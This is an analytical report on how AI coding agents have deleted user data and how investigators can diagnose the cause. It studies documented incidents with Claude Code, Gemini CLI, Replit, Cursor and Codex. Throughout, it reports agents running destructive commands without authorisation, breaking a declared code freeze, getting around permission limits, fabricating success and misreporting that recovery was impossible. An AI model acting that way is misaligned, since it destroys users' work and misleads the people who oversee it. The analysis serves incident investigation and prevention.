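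Liu and colleagues tested this by altering a fact in a file, letting the agent read the file, and restoring the original immediately afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 then answered 20 of 40 questions correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 24. All three answered all 40 correctly when the file did not change. A notice that the file had been modified raised the scores only to 26, 23 and 31. Because the test always changed the file right after the agent read it, the scores are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. The definition compares the observation with the state of the system at step `j`, so an investigator needs a snapshot or log from that moment.

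The agent may also have acted on an old fact when the current one was in its context. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) calls this "state drift". Giving the agent more information would not fix it. Peng and colleagues looked for something similar in 100 real coding sessions. A model flagged 60 possible cases in which an agent acted on an old fact despite contrary evidence, and 40 remained after a check of the passages the model cited.

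Many shell commands, including `cd` and `mkdir` on Linux, print nothing when they work, so it is usually reasonable to infer success from silence. However, some failures also print nothing. Empty search results are ambiguous too. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent a commercial service two searches that differed only in how they named a job level. The search for `vp` found 28,417 records and the one for `vice_president` found none, but neither returned an error. Similarly, an agent that asks which programs still use a database and gets an empty list may simply have worded the query badly.

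*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice such problems by inserting one fault into each run of a multi-step task. Across six models, the agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without a fault. Telling one pair of models to check every result made no measurable difference. These figures are only a rough guide, because a wrong value is not quite the same as silence, and the study counted a fault as missed if the agent noticed it but didn't mention it.

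An agent may keep a false picture of its environment even after an explicit warning. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) found in tests that agents warned about a suspect number still reported it in 64.4% of runs. A warning in the transcript therefore doesn't rule out this diagnosis. The investigator also has to check whether the agent's next steps took the warning into account.

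### How early the error begins

An agent may form the false belief behind a deletion long before it deletes anything. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, July 2026) examined when and why coding agents go wrong, using 3,843 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with automatic tests. The runs used seven models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each in three harnesses. To compare the 21 combinations fairly, the researchers analysed only the 89 tasks that all of them had covered. That left 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 failed.

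The paper identifies the decisive error in each failed run, the one that determined the failure, and assigns it a single cause. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people independently reviewed each full run and decided the final labels. The reviewers agreed well on causes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

| Cause of the decisive error | Meaning | Share of failed runs |
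|---|---|---|
| False premise | Acted on an unverified assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
| Knowledge gap | Lacked knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Specification neglect | Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Capability limitation | Chose a reasonable approach but carried it out wrongly | 8.8% |
| Environment blocker | Met an external obstacle | 8.8% |
| Output misreading | Misunderstood a command's output or an error message | 4.4% |
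| Ignored signal | Continued despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
| Premature action | Acted before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | None of the above | 0.6% |

The category "false premise" only partly matches "false picture". It includes assumptions about the task, some of which would be broad readings, while "output misreading" and "ignored signal" also cover agents that were wrong about their environment. In one run that Zhao and colleagues class as a false premise, the agent saw the message `sudo: not found`, which means that `sudo`, a program for running commands with administrator rights, is not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder it had been asked for, and created it somewhere else.

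In failed runs, which had a median length of 27 steps, the median decisive error came at step 7. The median point of lock-in, after which the researchers saw no successful recovery, was about step 12, and the first visible sign of failure came at about step 16. Within a single run, the typical gap between the decisive error and lock-in was only one step, so subtracting the medians overstates how long an agent has to recover.

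In one run, GPT-5, in a harness called Terminus2, had to build a website inside a git repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and `cd` into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent took this to mean that it was now in the repository, but it was still in `/app`, where it had started. The search probably found nothing, in which case the command as written would `cd` into the current folder and succeed without a message.

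At step 6 the agent tried to set up a branch and again saw no output. Git normally prints an error outside a repository, so the harness may not have passed it on. The agent then wrote the whole site in the wrong folder. It saw no error until step 23, when it tried to record its work and git reported that the folder was not a repository.

Suppose the agent had emptied the folder at step 7 to make room for the new site. The last few steps before the loss would show it clearing what it called the repository, with no sign of doubt, and would fit a broad reading of "build the site" quite well. To find the false picture, an investigator would have to go back to step 2 and notice that a command had printed nothing. Investigators should therefore trace the false belief back to where it first appears, which may be in an earlier session if the agent keeps notes.

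Reading a run forward from the beginning is less reliable. Zhao and colleagues took 600 of the runs, half of which had failed, and showed another model the opening parts without the outcomes. They asked it whether a failure had already locked in, and it caught at most 28.8% of the cases where one had. Unlike that model, an investigator knows what the agent destroyed, and so knows which belief to look for.

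An early mistake does not by itself prove this diagnosis, since 71% of the successful runs contained at least one error that the agent recovered from. The investigator has to check that the agent still held the false belief when it deleted the data, and that the deletion depended on that belief.

False statements made late in a session are especially unreliable evidence of what the agent believed when it acted. In 26% of failed runs the agent fabricated success, claiming results or completion on false evidence. In 84% of those cases the fabrication began at or after lock-in, so it was usually a consequence of the failure. If an agent deletes a database and then says that all the data is safe, that doesn't show it believed the data was safe when it issued the command.

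All of this evidence comes from failed benchmark tasks, not deletions. A run can fail its tests without losing any data, so the 30.7% is not an estimate of how many deletions begin with a false premise. Public reports of real losses don't provide that estimate either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) classifies 290 reports of agents misusing files. Its causes on the model's side include wrong goals, wrong scope, incorrect tool use, unfollowed instructions and prompt injection, but it has no separate category for a false picture of the environment. It counts an agent that deleted files when asked to archive them as having pursued a wrong goal. If that agent thought it had already made the archive, the mistake was in its picture of the environment, not its goal. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing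 had happened, which suggests that agents are often wrong about what they have just done.

### The DataTalks.Club database

The destruction of the DataTalks.Club course platform in February 2026 shows how a true belief can become false within one evening. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer who lost the database, describes what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata. He used Terraform to run his infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file listing the cloud resources it manages, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list.

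On 26 February Grigorev was using Claude Code to add a new website to the infrastructure that already ran the course platform. He had recently changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as nonexistent and began to build it again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to find the duplicates, since he wanted to delete only those.

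While the agent worked, he fetched an archive of the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system. It then said it would use `terraform destroy` because that would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates individually. The command deleted the network, the servers, the automatic snapshots and the database, which held two and a half years of coursework. AWS found a surviving snapshot and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

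In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) identifies the setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause. That mistake explains the duplicates, but it doesn't fully explain the deletion. If the first state file had still been in place, `terraform destroy` would probably have removed only the duplicates listed there. The deletion also depended on the agent's belief that the current state file listed only duplicates. That belief was true until the agent itself made it outdated by replacing the file. The restored file was also old, but it correctly showed that the production database existed.

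Grigorev published no transcript, so this is a reconstruction. The diagnosis would be wrong if the agent had listed the contents of the restored file, recognised the production database and gone ahead. His timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, so Terraform did not wait for anyone to confirm the list of resources. Human approval is a weak safeguard when the person has the same false picture as the agent. Grigorev saw the agent announce the command and let it run because he also thought it would delete only the duplicates.

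### The Gemini CLI file loss

In an older, simpler case from July 2025, an agent assumed that a command had succeeded because it saw no sign of failure. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) recounts the analysis of Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, on a Windows computer. He asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent ran `mkdir` to create a new folder, but the command failed. The agent then moved the files one by one to the folder it thought it had created.

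When the destination of a Windows `move` command doesn't exist, the command renames the file instead. Each file therefore got the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left. Gupta faults the agent for never checking whether the new folder existed, which it could have done with a single directory listing.

The agent had tried to create the folder, so its belief that the folder existed had a basis, though a poor one. Gupta called this a hallucination, which would suggest that the agent had invented the folder. According to a copy of a Hacker News discussion on frontpage, the agent later wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently". The word "likely" suggests that the agent was guessing. If `mkdir` returned an error message, the failure was not silent and the agent overlooked the message.

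This loss is better documented than most of its kind. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* links to what it calls a purported record of the full conversation. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* describes Gupta's original post as deleted. An investigator would check the record for the output of `mkdir` and for any directory listing between that command and the first file move.

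The `move` commands also did something the agent had not intended, which is an execution fault. But they would have worked if the folder had existed, so correcting the agent's earlier false picture would have prevented the loss.

### Telling a false picture from a broad reading

An investigator can separate the two diagnoses by asking whether the user would have accepted the agent's act if the agent had been right about its environment. Gupta had asked the agent to move his files, so he would have been satisfied if the folder had existed. Grigorev wanted the duplicates gone and would have accepted `terraform destroy` if the state file had listed nothing else. Both cases are malfunctions in the sense defined earlier.

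By this test, a false picture cannot fully explain the PocketOS deletion, because Crane would apparently have objected to losing a staging volume too. It does not explain Anthropic's example of the old branches at all, because the agent seems to have known where they were.

In this test, the investigator imagines the same act in a different environment. Peng and colleagues instead keep the environment fixed and correct the agent's belief. They attribute a failure to a wrong record only if the agent would have chosen a different action with the right one. An investigator needs both tests. An agent with permission to delete test copies might wrongly think that a database is one, yet delete it even after learning that it is live. The false belief would then not explain the loss. Only a replay can directly test whether correcting the belief changes the action, and it may also reveal whether the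 agent held the belief because it suited the task.

The acceptability test depends on the user's word, and a user who has just lost a database may struggle to say what they would have accepted the day before. The original request and earlier approvals in the session are better evidence. The test also assumes that the agent had a picture of its environment, and often the transcript doesn't show one. If Claude Code deleted `.env.old` in Qu and colleagues' experiment without first opening it or mentioning a second copy, the transcript shows only that it did not check, which fits both diagnoses equally well.

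## Third diagnosis: the command did more than the agent meant

An agent that understands the request and knows its environment can still write a command that does the wrong thing. In an execution fault, the command destroys something other than the target the agent named. In June 2026, an agent in Cursor tried to delete one empty folder on a Windows desktop and wiped about 200 gigabytes from the C: drive.

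An investigator needs evidence of both the agent's intended target and the actual damage. The agent may have named its target in a message, in its reasoning trace or in the short description that some harnesses attach to a tool call. The command's output, a system log or a comparison of files before and after can show what was lost.

### Running the command without the model

The best test is to run the same command, without the model, in a disposable virtual machine with the same operating system, shells, working folder and permissions as the original. The investigator first puts worthless files inside and outside the target named in the command. If files outside the target disappear, the command is enough to explain the extra damage. If only the target disappears, either the copy differs from the original in some way that matters or another program caused the extra damage. A single run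 can be very informative because a shell command normally does the same thing whenever it starts from the same state, whereas a language model may respond differently each time.

The command should come from the raw transcript, because it has to be exact to the character. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user quotes a deletion command with no backslashes before the inner quotation marks. The agent may have written it that way, or the forum's software may have dropped the backslashes, and the two versions could delete different files.

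The test does not show what the agent meant, and it cannot by itself distinguish an execution fault from a false picture of the environment. For example, Gemini CLI's `move` commands would overwrite files in any copy that lacked the destination folder. The investigator should therefore run the command again in a copy that matches what the agent believed. Gemini's commands would work there because the folder would exist, but a command with an execution fault would still go wrong.

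### The home-directory sign

In December 2025, a Mac user asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. The agent ran this command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The program `rm` deletes the files listed after it. The option `-r` makes it delete folders and everything inside them, and `-f` stops it from asking for confirmation. Before `rm` starts, the shell replaces an unquoted `~` at the start of a word with the path of the user's home directory, according to the Bash manual as quoted in the mailing-list post *delete ~ directory*. So `rm` received the paths of three project folders and the home directory, which held the user's documents, stored passwords and Claude credentials.

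The user's post, copied in *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, contains the command and some signs of the damage. The explanation that the agent "accidentally included" `~/`, quoted in Willison (2025), comes from another Claude session that read the log afterwards. The log can show that `~/` was in the command, but "accidentally" is an interpretation.

Commenters on *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, a discussion started by tamnd, proposed other explanations. Many blamed the user for turning off permission prompts, which would explain why nobody stopped the command but not why the agent wrote it. Some thought the agent had lost track of its current folder, but that is unlikely to be the reason, because `~/` means the home directory whatever folder the agent is in. A few suspected the user had made up the story.

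Docker, which sells isolated environments for agents, concedes in its series *AI Coding Agent Horror Stories* that nobody knows exactly why the agent added `~/`. It guesses that the agent thought "clean up" included the home directory, used `~/` as a meaningless separator, or copied a pattern from its training data. The first guess would make this a broad reading of the request, because the agent would have deleted what it meant to delete. Docker also prints a request to remove unused test files, patches and plan documents, but that wording isn't in the user's post, so it can't be used as evidence of what the agent meant to delete.

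The transcript might show what the agent meant to delete. Running the command in a copy would not, since everyone agrees on what it does. In a case from November 2025 that Docker summarises, Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~`. It later tried to remove that folder with `rm -rf ~`, and the shell substituted the home directory. That was clearly an execution fault, because the agent meant to delete only the stray folder. The agent in the December case could have seen a similar folder in a listing of the repository, next to `tests/` and `patches/`. If the transcript contained such a listing, an execution fault would be by far the best explanation.

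### Quotation marks between two shells

Windows has two common shells, PowerShell and the older `cmd`, and agents sometimes use one to call the other. In February 2026, a user of OpenAI's Codex lost the contents of an F: drive this way. The task was to remove `pycache` folders, which hold temporary files for Python. *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* (Herter, 2026) reports that the script put a backslash before quotation marks where PowerShell requires a backtick. Gizmochina adds that this reduced the path to a single backslash.

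Neither account prints the script, but users of Cursor have published commands with the same fault. They have this form:

`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"C:\path\folder\""`

If PowerShell reads the command first, the fault works as follows:

1. PowerShell takes the first quotation mark as the start of a piece of text.
2. The agent put a backslash before the next quotation mark so that it would not end the text. PowerShell treats that backslash as an ordinary character, so the text ends there, as `rmdir /s /q \`.
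3. `cmd` runs `rmdir`, which removes folders, with `\` as its first target.
4. A lone `\` means the root of the current drive. The option `/s` extends the deletion to everything below it, and `/q` turns off the request for confirmation.

Reports of the February case disagree about the circumstances. Gizmochina describes a user who asked for a simple script, while TechRounder's *When Your AI Deletes Your Drive* describes an agent with full permissions that ran `rmdir /s /q F:\` once for each folder it was supposed to clean. The mechanism is the same in both, but the user could have read the code only in Gizmochina's version.

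The June 2026 case is much better documented. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a user describes asking Cursor to move a folder from the desktop to another drive. After the move succeeded, the agent decided to delete the empty folder left behind. It labelled its command "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd" and added a check of whether that one folder still existed. The label and the check both identify that folder as the target, and the agent wrote them before the loss.

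The command's output was about 95 kilobytes of "access denied" messages for files in places such as the Program Files folder. Removing an empty folder would not have produced them. The paths in the messages begin with `\` and no drive letter, which fits a target of `\`, the root of the drive. The agent had also joined two commands with a semicolon, which PowerShell allows and `cmd` does not, so PowerShell probably read the text first. The user says another log matches the time of the command, but that match is weak because its entries came 13 and 22 minutes later. Even so, the output leaves little room for another explanation. A Cursor employee replied that the company already knew of this behaviour on Windows.

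A month later, the same form of command wiped another Cursor user's D: drive. In *[Windows] Agent Shell*, the user reports that Windows recorded about 210,000 file deletions in the roughly 40 seconds the command ran. The user blames the combination of a backslash before the closing quotation mark and a shell whose working folder was the one being deleted. A Cursor employee confirmed the problem with the quotation marks but didn't comment on the working folder.

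The user suggests comparing the command with a safer version that starts in a higher folder and has no backslash before the closing quotation mark. That changes two things at once, so it can't show which one matters. A better test is to change the drive the command runs from. If the PowerShell explanation is right and the real target is `\`, running the command from a folder on another drive should wipe that drive, not the one named in the path. An investigator can check this safely by replacing `rmdir` with a program that only prints what it receives.

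Running the commands separately can also correct a user's diagnosis. In *Possible catastrophic deletion triggered by Remove-Item path expansion in Cursor*, from October 2025, a user who lost an F: drive blames `Remove-Item`, PowerShell's deletion command. The folder names contained square brackets, which PowerShell treats as a search pattern, so the first attempt to delete them probably matched nothing. After more attempts, the agent switched to `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"...\""`, which has the known fault and is much more likely to be the cause.

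Evidence from timing alone is weaker. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a Codex user describes a similar command that was supposed to delete a small test folder but ran for about 14 seconds and left the workspace nearly empty. The user hypothesizes that the target had become the workspace. The long run suggests a large deletion, but a deletion starting from the drive root would also have taken a while, and the user doesn't describe the rest of the drive.

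### Junctions into live folders

A junction is an entry in a Windows folder that looks like a subfolder but points to a folder stored elsewhere. It lets a test environment use a large set of files without copying them. Junctions are dangerous during a recursive deletion, in which a program deletes every file in a folder and does the same in each subfolder. When the program reaches a junction, it should remove only the junction. If it treats the junction as an ordinary subfolder, it deletes the real files in the other location.

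This apparently happened to a developer using Claude Code in September 2026. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data. While rebuilding a test environment, it followed Windows junctions into the live files. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez, attributes the loss of 48,218 files to a cleanup script the agent had written, which failed to recognise certain links. The deletion also damaged the project's Git data. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, notes that the lost data could have helped to undo the changes.

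The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the precise figures suggest. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relies on a Reddit post that its author later deleted, and calls the loss alleged. SC Media UK relies on TechRadar, so its account is not independent confirmation. None of the coverage quoted here reproduces the script, and without it nobody can tell which check failed.

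With the script, the investigator could test this on a copy by running it once with the junctions in place and once with ordinary folders instead. If the script reached the live files only through the junctions, that would confirm the mechanism. Making the copy needs care because many copying tools follow junctions and create ordinary folders in their place, which would make the script appear harmless.

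Even a successful test would not settle the classification. If the agent had created the junctions or seen them in a listing, the script failed to do what the agent meant, which is an execution fault. If the agent didn't know that the test environment contained junctions, it also had a false picture of that environment. A competent programmer would still have allowed for links in a script that deletes folders on Windows, so the script is faulty either way.

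A case from August 2026 could also be either a false picture or an execution fault. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup, which would be a false picture, but it called its error a "typo", which would be an execution fault. The agent's reasoning before the command would be better evidence of which it was than its apology.

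### Whether the agent did it at all

In all these cases, the investigator assumes that a command from the agent destroyed the data. But the harness and other programs on the computer also run their own commands.

| Source of the deletion | What the transcript shows | What a test would show |
|---|---|---|
| Command written badly by the agent | The faulty command, already in the tool call | The command destroys the same data without the model |
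| Defect in the harness or a tool | No such command, or a correct one that the harness altered | The agent's original commands are harmless, but the harness or tool still causes the loss |
| Program unconnected with the agent | No command that explains the loss | The loss continues with the agent and its harness switched off |

By this standard, the June command was badly written, because the faulty quotation marks were already in the tool call that Cursor stored. Cursor could have caught the fault but apparently did not introduce it. By contrast, Razumovskiy reports in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* that all uncommitted changes disappeared while an agent was working. A Cursor employee replied that an internal Cursor operation had apparently run the two Git commands without asking. The changes were probably recoverable, because `git stash` saves work before removing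 it from the working directory.

Even the company that makes the harness can have trouble finding defects of this kind. In spring 2026, Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause of a bug in Claude Code, partly because the bug appeared only in stale sessions. The harness may therefore have caused a loss even if a few attempts to reproduce the loss fail.

In the Codex thread, another user reports that the contents of a friend's Documents folder on a Mac disappeared on 22 September 2026, the day the friend first used Codex. The session log contains no command that deletes anything there, and the agent had permission to write only in its own subfolder. Something changed the Trash at 17:38:12, five seconds before the app started its first session. The user suspects a fault in the app's setup. The timing makes that plausible and is strong evidence against a bad command from the agent,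 which had not yet run any, but another program or a person could also have emptied the folder.

*On August 12, 2026, between approximately 21:48 and 21:55, a recursive deletion* is more cautious than most reports of such losses. Much of a C: drive disappeared while the Codex app was in use for a problem with a graphics program. A search of the task history found no matching command, so the report claims no cause. It asks OpenAI for the exact command, the working folder, the path or variable passed to the command, and how the system resolved that path. Those details would be enough to run the test.

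### The repository that reset itself every ten minutes

In March 2026, a user gathered a lot of evidence against the wrong program. The user reported, in issue 40710 on Claude Code's public bug tracker, that Claude Code was running `git fetch origin` and `git reset --hard origin/main` on a project every ten minutes. Together these commands download the latest version from the server and replace the local files with it, which destroys uncommitted edits to any file that Git tracks.

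*The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) lists the evidence and calls it thorough. Git's history showed more than 95 resets at exact ten-minute intervals. The user had changed a file, waited and watched the change vanish. A file-monitoring program had recorded Git's lock files appearing at the moment of each reset. Claude Code was supposedly the only program touching the repository, and its compiled code contained functions that could fetch from a server. Bob treats the accusation as established, proposes repairs and speculates about why Anthropic released such a feature.

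Most of this evidence showed that the resets were happening and when, but not which program caused them. The functions in the compiled code showed only that Claude Code could fetch, as many programs can. The case against Claude Code therefore depended heavily on the claim that no other program was involved. The user had tested this claim by checking for Git processes every 0.1 seconds, and had found none.

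Sampling detects a process only if it is running when a sample is taken. If samples are 100 milliseconds apart, a command that lasts 10 milliseconds has a one in ten chance of being seen. The chance of missing ten such commands in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. One commentator therefore suggested replacing the `git` program with a wrapper that records every call before passing it on. Others recommended tools that log each new process as it starts, however briefly it runs.

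Short commands may not fully explain why no Git process appeared, because a download from a server often takes longer than a tenth of a second. A program can also carry out Git operations through a built-in library, without starting a process called `git`. Bob used this possibility to explain how Claude Code could be responsible, but it applied equally to every other program on the computer.

A programmer who investigated correctly found that no code in Claude Code runs this reset, but wrongly guessed that the user had scheduled it through a repeated prompt. The user later said the cause was their own tool, which they had been running locally for testing. When its settings pointed to a local folder, the tool reset that folder to match the server each time it checked for changes.

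After this announcement, another commentator said that the user had never thought of switching Claude Code off for ten minutes. The resets would have continued, which would have shown with little effort that Claude Code wasn't causing them. This test is less useful for a single deletion, which may not happen again, so an investigator has to rely on logs that record which process deleted each file. The Windows record in the July case lacked that information, and the user could connect the deletions to the agent only because the command's error messages listed the same parts of the drive.

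### Malfunction or lack of skill

Under the definitions used here, a badly written command is a malfunction, because the agent meant something the user would accept. One could object that nothing malfunctioned when an agent wrote the wrong quotation marks. On this view, the model hadn't learned PowerShell's rules well enough, or confused them with another shell's, as a beginner might, and produced the sort of command it usually produces.

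A repeated error is more likely to reflect a lack of skill than a slip. The same faulty form appears in reports from October 2025 to July 2026, from users of both Cursor and Codex, and at least one of the models came from xAI. That suggests a common weakness in how models handle Windows. The `~/` at the end of the December command looks more like a slip, although one command isn't enough evidence to be sure.

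Skill may also depend on which model the harness uses. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes a loss in August 2026 to a variable collision, in which two parts of a program use the same name for different values. Shortly before the loss, Anthropic's safety system had switched the session to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the article suggests that the switch may have contributed. Supporting that would require evidence that the original model makes this mistake less often on the same task.

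Developers can correct a gap in knowledge by training the model on the rules, but training is less dependable against slips, since even a model that knows a rule may occasionally break it. Developers can also avoid the problem by telling agents not to call one shell from another. Contributors to the Codex discussion recommend `Remove-Item -LiteralPath`, which takes the path exactly as written and would also have handled the square brackets in the October case.

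Human review is a poor safeguard against both. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a Cursor employee agrees that the command "looks fine right up until the path resolves to the drive root". A filter that searches the text for a drive root has the same weakness, because the text names a harmless subfolder. The harness has to work out the final target, following any links, and refuse to delete a drive root, a home directory or anything outside the folder the agent named. Better still, it can offer a deletion tool that receives the path as a separate value, so no shell has to interpret quotation marks. These checks would stop unskilled and careless commands, but not an agent that meant to delete the whole folder.

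## Fourth diagnosis: the agent was told not to and did it anyway

An agent may delete the folder it meant to delete even though its user had told it to leave that folder alone. Saying that the agent ignored an instruction doesn't explain whether it received the instruction, still had it when it acted, understood it, or chose to break it. Some studies of agent sessions use "instruction-following failure" just as loosely, for any failure that has no better explanation.

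An investigator first has to establish that a ban existed, covered the deletion, and was in force at the time. The published rules at PocketOS do not clearly cover the deletion there. If the user wrote "fine, go ahead" shortly before the loss, the dispute may be about what the user agreed to, and the better diagnosis is that the agent read the permission broadly.

### Four ways a ban can fail

| What happened to the ban | Record that identifies it | Finding that refutes it |
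|---|---|---|
| It never entered the context | The full context of every step up to the deletion, with no ban in any of them | The ban appears in one of them |
| Compaction removed it | An early context with the ban, and the context at the deletion without it | The ban, or an accurate summary of it, was still there at the deletion |
| It was present, but the agent did not see that it applied | The ban in the context at the deletion, and reasoning that treats the command as harmless or permitted | Earlier text in which the agent recognises that the ban covers this command |
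| It was present, and the agent recognised and overrode it | The ban in the context at the deletion, and text before the command that acknowledges it | A later message that lifted the ban, or reasoning that shows the agent thought one had |

A ban may never reach the model because the user wrote it in a file that the harness doesn't load. The user can see the ban in the project folder and assumes the agent has it too. The ban may also be missing because the user gave it in an earlier session, or because an agent handed part of its work to a second agent without passing the ban on.

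Compaction can remove a ban that the agent has been obeying for hours, as happened to the e-mail assistant in Wang and colleagues' catalogue. The most useful record is the summary that replaced the earlier conversation. It may have omitted the ban or weakened it, for example by changing "never delete without asking" to "be careful with deletions".

If the ban was still in the context, the investigator needs to read the reasoning the agent wrote before running the command. An agent that wrote "This only clears a cache, so the freeze doesn't matter" thought the ban did not apply, while one that wrote "The user said no changes, but the tests won't pass otherwise" overrode it. Often the reasoning doesn't mention the ban at all. The investigator can then say that the ban was present and did not stop the agent, but not whether the agent overlooked it or recognised it without writing so.

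The fix depends on why the ban failed. If the ban never reached the agent, someone has to change what the harness loads. If compaction removed it, the harness should reinsert it after each summary. If the agent misunderstood the ban, the wording should name the forbidden commands. Rewording won't reliably stop an agent that knowingly breaks a ban, so the harness or the database has to refuse the command.

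### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent several days building an app with Replit's agent. The app used a database of business contacts. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", but on 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the production database. According to Fortune, the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

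The agent first described the loss as something it had discovered. According to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, it told Lemkin that the system had worked when he last logged in but that the database now appeared empty. It then wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" when it saw the empty database. It said it had thought the command was safe because the database tool Drizzle had reported "No changes detected". It also admitted breaking the rule "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" in `replit.md`, a file of instructions for the agent.

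According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the file also required the agent to show every proposed change before making it, and the model was apparently Claude 4 Sonnet. When Lemkin questioned it further, the agent confirmed that it had deleted the whole production database during the freeze.

Parts of this account are hard to reconcile. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* explains that a similar Prisma command updates a database to match the structure recorded in the code. This can destroy data if, for example, the code no longer lists a table. But if the database was already empty when the agent ran `db:push`, that command did not empty it, and if Drizzle had found nothing to change, the command should have done nothing.

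An earlier command may have caused the loss. Or the database may only have looked empty at first, perhaps because the agent had queried the wrong one, and `db:push` may then have deleted the records despite Drizzle's message. A database log would show which command deleted them, but none of these accounts includes one.

The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a 19 July post in which Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation said a rollback also undid database changes. That part of the documentation describes the development environment, though, so Lemkin could not have been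 certain from it that he could recover a production database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database while working in development. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, improve rollbacks and add a mode in which the agent can only plan, but these fixes don't show why the ban failed.

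Good evidence shows that a ban existed and that the agent broke it, but the evidence on why the ban failed is weak. The agent could quote the rule in `replit.md` afterwards, so it had access to the file, but it may have opened it only when Lemkin questioned it. Its remark about "No changes detected" suggests that it knew about the ban but thought it did not apply, since a command that changes nothing would not break a rule against changes. Its statement that it "panicked" fits better with an override, in which it knew the ban applied and broke it anyway.

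The first of these two explanations has slightly more support, because the agent gave a specific reason for thinking the command was safe. However, both rely on statements the agent wrote after the loss. None of the accounts includes the context or reasoning from before the command, so the published evidence does not establish any of the four cases.

Lemkin's experience with other freezes doesn't settle the question either. In a post embedded in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, he complained of the agent "constantly ignoring code freezes". It broke another one on 20 July, in what he said was the first conversation of the day. Compaction is an unlikely explanation that early. If Lemkin had declared the freeze the day before, the harness may not have carried it over into the new conversation, but if he had just declared it, the agent probably had it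 in its context.

Lemkin also said he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this". "This" may refer to inventing data, because in The Register's report the remark follows a description of a database that the agent had filled with 4,000 records of fictional people. The remark is therefore not clear evidence that the agent overrode a ban on deletion.

### What Breaks When LLMs Code?

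*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) is the largest collection of similar complaints. Al Hasan and Biswas gathered 16,586 issues (public bug reports and requests) from the pages of 13 AI models and coding tools on the code-hosting site GitHub. They used votes from three language models to select 789 issues as descriptions of safety failures. Three people reviewed these and confirmed 547 incidents in which an agent did unintended harm during ordinary work. The study rates 326 of the incidents as high or critical severity.

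The most common failure was "constraint and instruction violation" (221 incidents, 40.4%), in which an agent fails to follow an explicit constraint or disregards a direct instruction. The second was "destructive operations" (134 incidents, 24.5%), in which an agent runs commands that permanently delete user data, code or system files without authorisation. In one such incident, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session. The third was "authorization bypass" (100 incidents), in which an agent gets around access controls, lists of forbidden actions or limits on its permissions.

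One incident can have several labels. Some of the agents behind the 134 destructive operations may have had no instruction against deleting anything, so that figure is not a count of deletions that broke a ban. It also doesn't include every loss, since data loss was a consequence in 170 of the study's incidents.

Al Hasan and Biswas also assigned contributing factors:

| Contributing factor | Meaning | Incidents | Share |
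|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction prioritisation failure | Put the main task ahead of the user's constraints | 244 | 44.6% |
| Security criticality blindness | Treated sensitive files like any others | 141 | 25.8% |
| Agentic hallucination | Acted on a plausible but false idea of the system or plan | 136 | 24.9% |
| Tool and API misconfiguration | Set up tools from general knowledge without checking the environment | 134 | 24.5% |
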